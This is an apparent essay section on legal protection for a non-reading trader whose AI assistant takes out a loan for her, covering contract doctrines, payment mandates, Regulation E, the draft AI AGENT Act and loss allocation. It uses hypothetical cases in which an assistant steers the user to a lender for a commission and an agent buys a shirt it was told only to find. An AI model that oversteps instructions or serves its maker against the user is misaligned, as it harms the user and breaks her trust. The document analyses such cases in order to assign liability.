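The oldest exception is *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed". It cancels a signature if the document was fundamentally different from what the signer believed it to be and she had not been careless. Courts apply it narrowly. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow whose glasses were broken signed a document that transferred her house to her nephew's associate. She thought it was a gift to the nephew, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held her to it. In *Petelin v Cullen* (1975), however, the High Court of Australia released a landowner who could not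 read English. He had signed an extension of an option to buy his land, believing it was a receipt.

The trader knew she was taking out a loan. A court would probably treat the copying of her contacts as a term she missed, which is not enough to win her case. She would have a much better case if her assistant had told her she was only comparing offers.

#### Taking advantage of a known weakness

Under the doctrine of unconscionable dealing, Australian courts can also set aside a contract if one side exploited the other's special disadvantage. The leading case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). *Unconscionability*, a chief justice's speech from the Federal Court of Australia, describes the Amadios as Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English and little formal education. Their son's building company was deep in debt, and the bank wanted security before it would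 lend more.

The bank manager brought the documents to the parents' home and, according to Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*, explained nothing. The Amadios thought their guarantee was limited to $50,000, but it was unlimited. When the company failed, the bank moved to sell their property. The High Court set the guarantee aside, with one of the five judges dissenting.

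The decision depended on what the bank knew. It knew how badly the son's company was doing, and its manager had met the parents. In the High Court of Australia's *Garcia v National Australia Bank Ltd* (1998), a wife who had guaranteed her husband's debts could not use the same argument. The trial judge described her as "an intelligent articulate lady with a professional position" and found nothing that should have made the bank suspicious. She won under a different rule, which protects wives who give such guarantees.

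This creates a problem for anyone who borrows through an agent. If the trader filled in Lender A's form herself, her mistakes might show the lender that she couldn't understand it. But her assistant submits an error-free application, which hides her disadvantage and may weaken her case. She could still argue that a lender that recruits customers through voice assistants ought to know that many of those customers can't read.

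The assistant could tell the lender that the user relies on a spoken explanation. An honest lender would then have to take more care, but a dishonest one could use the information to target her. The assistant should ask her first, and shouldn't volunteer this to a lender that has already tried to mislead her.

#### Independent advice

English law has a procedure for a related case, in which someone guarantees the debts of a spouse or relative. The House of Lords set it out in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals, most of them about wives who had put up the family home as security. According to Estates Gazette's summary, the bank must contact the wife directly, ask which solicitor she wants, and tell her that it will require written confirmation from the solicitor. The bank must normally send the solicitor the financial details too.

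The solicitor should meet the wife without her husband and explain in plain language what the documents are, what she could lose, how serious the risk is and that she has a choice. The solicitor should then ask whether she wants to go ahead. The decision is hers, so the solicitor usually can't veto a bad deal.

The judges set this minimum because much of the existing advice was worthless. The Law Society of Scotland quotes a passage from Lord Nicholls's speech that calls the system "a charade" offering a wife little or no protection. A solicitor could sign a certificate after a hurried conversation, and the bank could rely on it.

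*Etridge* would not help the trader with her own loan, because she is not guaranteeing anyone else's debt. It would apply if Lender A asked her sister to guarantee the loan. Still, the steps in *Etridge* suit the trader's situation well, especially the private meeting and the lender's duty to hand over the figures. They require more than an impartial witness, who gives no advice.

A certificate of advice does not guarantee that a court will enforce an agreement. In *Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022), the borrower and guarantor had both provided certificates of independent legal and financial advice, but all five judges of the High Court of Australia allowed the guarantor's appeal. Bright Law's *Case note* reports that the court set aside the loan, the mortgages and the guarantee. A company that stores a "passed" result from a comprehension test should not assume that the result will protect it in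 court.

#### A duty to translate

Section 1632 of the California Civil Code applies to businesses that negotiate certain contracts, including many consumer loans, mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean. The business must give the customer a written translation of the contract before she signs. If it doesn't, she can cancel.

The duty doesn't apply if the customer negotiates through her own interpreter, who must be an adult fluent in both languages and have no connection to the business. The legislature wrote this exception with human interpreters in mind. If a Spanish-speaking borrower's AI assistant negotiates entirely in English, the lender may argue that it never negotiated in Spanish. If that argument succeeded, she would lose her right to a translation from the lender and have to depend on her assistant's. A written translation is also no use to someone who can't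 read in any language, so the trader would need a spoken one.

### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies are building records of what users have told their agents to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses cryptographically signed records called mandates. In Google's original design, one mandate records the user's instruction and another records the exact basket and price. The user's device signs each mandate with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even one digit in the record.

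Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, explains why records need to link a charge to the task the user set. In the example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop can show that the order came through her account, the agent's maker has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to her instruction.

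Luitel proposes that the maker turn the user's instruction into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as "no purchase". The user approves the limits, and every request carries a reference number for the task. The shop checks the limits before it takes the money. AP2 provides some of this, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

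For Lender A's loan, a mandate would settle some questions and leave others open:

| Question | Does a valid mandate answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the trader's phone approve a repayment of 12,400? | Yes |
| Did someone change the amount afterward? | Yes |
| Did the assistant understand what she wanted? | No |
| Did she know that the lender would copy her contacts? | No |
| Did a commission influence the recommendation? | No |

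Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, makes a similar point about a family holiday. An agent stays within its $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach. The user authorized every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and say when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

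That would help the agent's judgment but not the user's understanding. In Luitel's design, the trader approves a structured version of her own instruction, which assumes that she can read it and spot a mistake. If she can't, her signature on the mandate shows no more understanding than her tap on "Allow". The signature may even hurt her, because it gives Lender A strong evidence that she agreed.

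The assistant could attach what it told the trader and her recorded answers to the comprehension questions, which would be better evidence. If she said that the lender "only calls me", the recording would show that she had misunderstood. She needs her own copy because the assistant's maker has little reason to keep a recording that could cost it money.

### The dispute over agents' purchases

Regulation E gives US bank customers recourse when a debit card payment or other electronic transfer goes wrong. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) notes that banks can be liable for unauthorized or incorrect transfers, and asks whether a customer has authorized what her agent does.

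The regulation defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the customer starts without authority and that does not benefit her. It excludes transfers by someone she gave access to, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has her permission. According to Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce*, it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under this exclusion. The customer could lose either way, because if the agent is a person, she gave it access, and if it is only a tool, the bank can say that she made the transfer herself. The transfer is also not incorrect in the ordinary sense if the bank sent exactly what the agent requested.

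Companies differ on who bears the loss. Citi, PNC and Citizens say customers are liable for what agents do with their accounts (Inteligencia, *AI Agent Liability*, 2026). American Express is extending its purchase protection to transactions by agents (Tearsheet, *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*). At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, so a user's protection may depend on which card her agent used, and few people would think to check that.

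These rules would do little for the trader even if she banked in the United States, because her loss comes from a contract and Lender A's debits would match that contract. But the same regulation bars most lenders from making automatic debit a condition of a loan, so she could insist on paying another way.

OpenAI avoids part of the problem for now because its ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman thinks this safeguard won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that always asks only makes checkout faster. That is true for groceries, but approval is worth keeping for loans. Even then, approval alone should not shift the loss to a user who could not judge what she approved.

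### Loyalty that the user cannot sign away

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on July 21, 2026. It would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms and impose duties on the agent like those of a trustee or lawyer.

The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists those duties. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her foreseeable harm, or go against her instructions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records that she can request, and use her data only for the service she asked for.

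The most important provision for someone who can't read is that no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive these duties. A user's reasonable expectations also count, even if the small print contradicts them. If the trader's assistant steered her to Lender A to earn the commission, its maker could not defend itself by pointing to a disclosure she had accepted.

Other proposals rely more on disclosure. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) argues that the companies that build and run agents should owe users a duty of loyalty "free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". That wording could allow a commission that the maker has disclosed. In the book experiment described earlier, labels barely reduced the effect of a persuasive chatbot, so the Senate draft protects users better on this point.

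The bill has serious limits, though. It applies to agents that deal with platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so it would not cover an agent dealing with a small lender's website. The draft holds a provider responsible for "a pattern or practice" of violations, so a single bad recommendation might not count against the provider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the introduced bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and is not yet law.

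### What regulators can do already

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September 2026 that existing law already covers agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, because this lets companies avoid blame for what they caused. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

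This is a good answer to a company that blames its own software. It is less helpful to the trader, because she also told a tool to do something, and Lender A could use the same comparison to argue that the loan is her responsibility. The useful difference is control, since the maker chose the assistant's instructions, accepted the commission and could have tested the advice, whereas the trader could do none of these.

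The FTC also proposed a policy statement in July. As Holland & Knight (2026) describe it, a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts an AI system's output to pursue undisclosed objectives. Secretly promoting Lender A seems to fit. But the FTC (2026) presented the statement mainly as a response to state laws that it believes force companies to alter truthful output, so the agency may not have had commissions in mind. Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, so the trader could complain but would depend on the agency to act.

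*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Christoph Busch's July 2026 paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a more basic problem with European consumer law, which assumes that a human makes the purchase. For example, a consumer must explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges her to pay, and it is unresolved whether an agent can do this for her. The law protects consumers from dark patterns but has no equivalent protection for their agents, so the trader may be unprotected if Lender A's page tricks her assistant rather than her.

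When the paper came out, CERRE expected the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, in the third quarter of 2026. Busch wants lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made through agents are valid, and to have companies build information, consent and redress into the technical standards that agents use. Busch would also apply different rules to agents that ask the user to confirm every step and agents that act alone. That distinction should matter little for a user who can't judge the steps, because her confirmations don't make the agent safer.

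Europeans have one protection that works even if they didn't understand what they signed. They can withdraw from most consumer credit agreements within 14 days without giving a reason, as long as they repay the money with interest. That would give the trader's sister time to read the contract, but it would not get the contacts back.

### Dividing the loss on Lender A's loan

Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they made whichever party had not adopted chip technology pay for certain kinds of fraud. For the trader's loan, this principle gives different answers depending on what went wrong:

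| What went wrong | Who should pay |
|---|---|
| The assistant ignored her request for the cheapest loan | Its maker |
| The assistant went ahead although she had misunderstood a term | Its maker |
| Lender A hid a fee or misdescribed its use of contacts | Lender A |
| She understood both loans and chose Lender A for its speed | The trader |

The maker should also have to prove that the user understood, because it controls the test and the records. If it can't produce her answers, it should not be able to rely on her approval. The exception is an emergency in which the maker followed rules that outsiders had approved in advance.

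Liability changes the maker's behavior only if the maker expects to pay. Suppose it earns 300 (an invented figure) each time it steers a user to Lender A, and owes her the extra 1,700 if she makes a successful claim. Steering is unprofitable if more than about 18% of those users claim successfully (300 ÷ 1,700). But people who can't judge a loan often won't notice that they got the wrong one. If only 5% claim successfully, the maker pays an average of 85 for every 300 it earns.

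Paying 6,000 per successful claim would offset this, since 5% of 6,000 is 300. Regular outside audits would be better, with refunds for every affected user, whether or not they complained. The auditor could use the recorded requests to find people who asked for the cheapest loan but got Lender A's. Liability would then work for users who can't check the advice, because the auditor checks it for them afterward.

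Makers might respond by turning away people like the trader, whose misunderstandings could cost the makers money. Insurance could make them less likely to do so. If one loan recommendation in fifty leads to a payment of 1,700, the average cost is 34 per recommendation, which the maker could spread across all its customers. Regulators would still have to check whether makers refuse people who read little at a higher rate than others with the same needs.

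Compensation works for the 1,700 because that loss was money. The trader could also get damages for the contacts and an order that the lender delete its copy, but by then the lender may have called her customers or sold their numbers.
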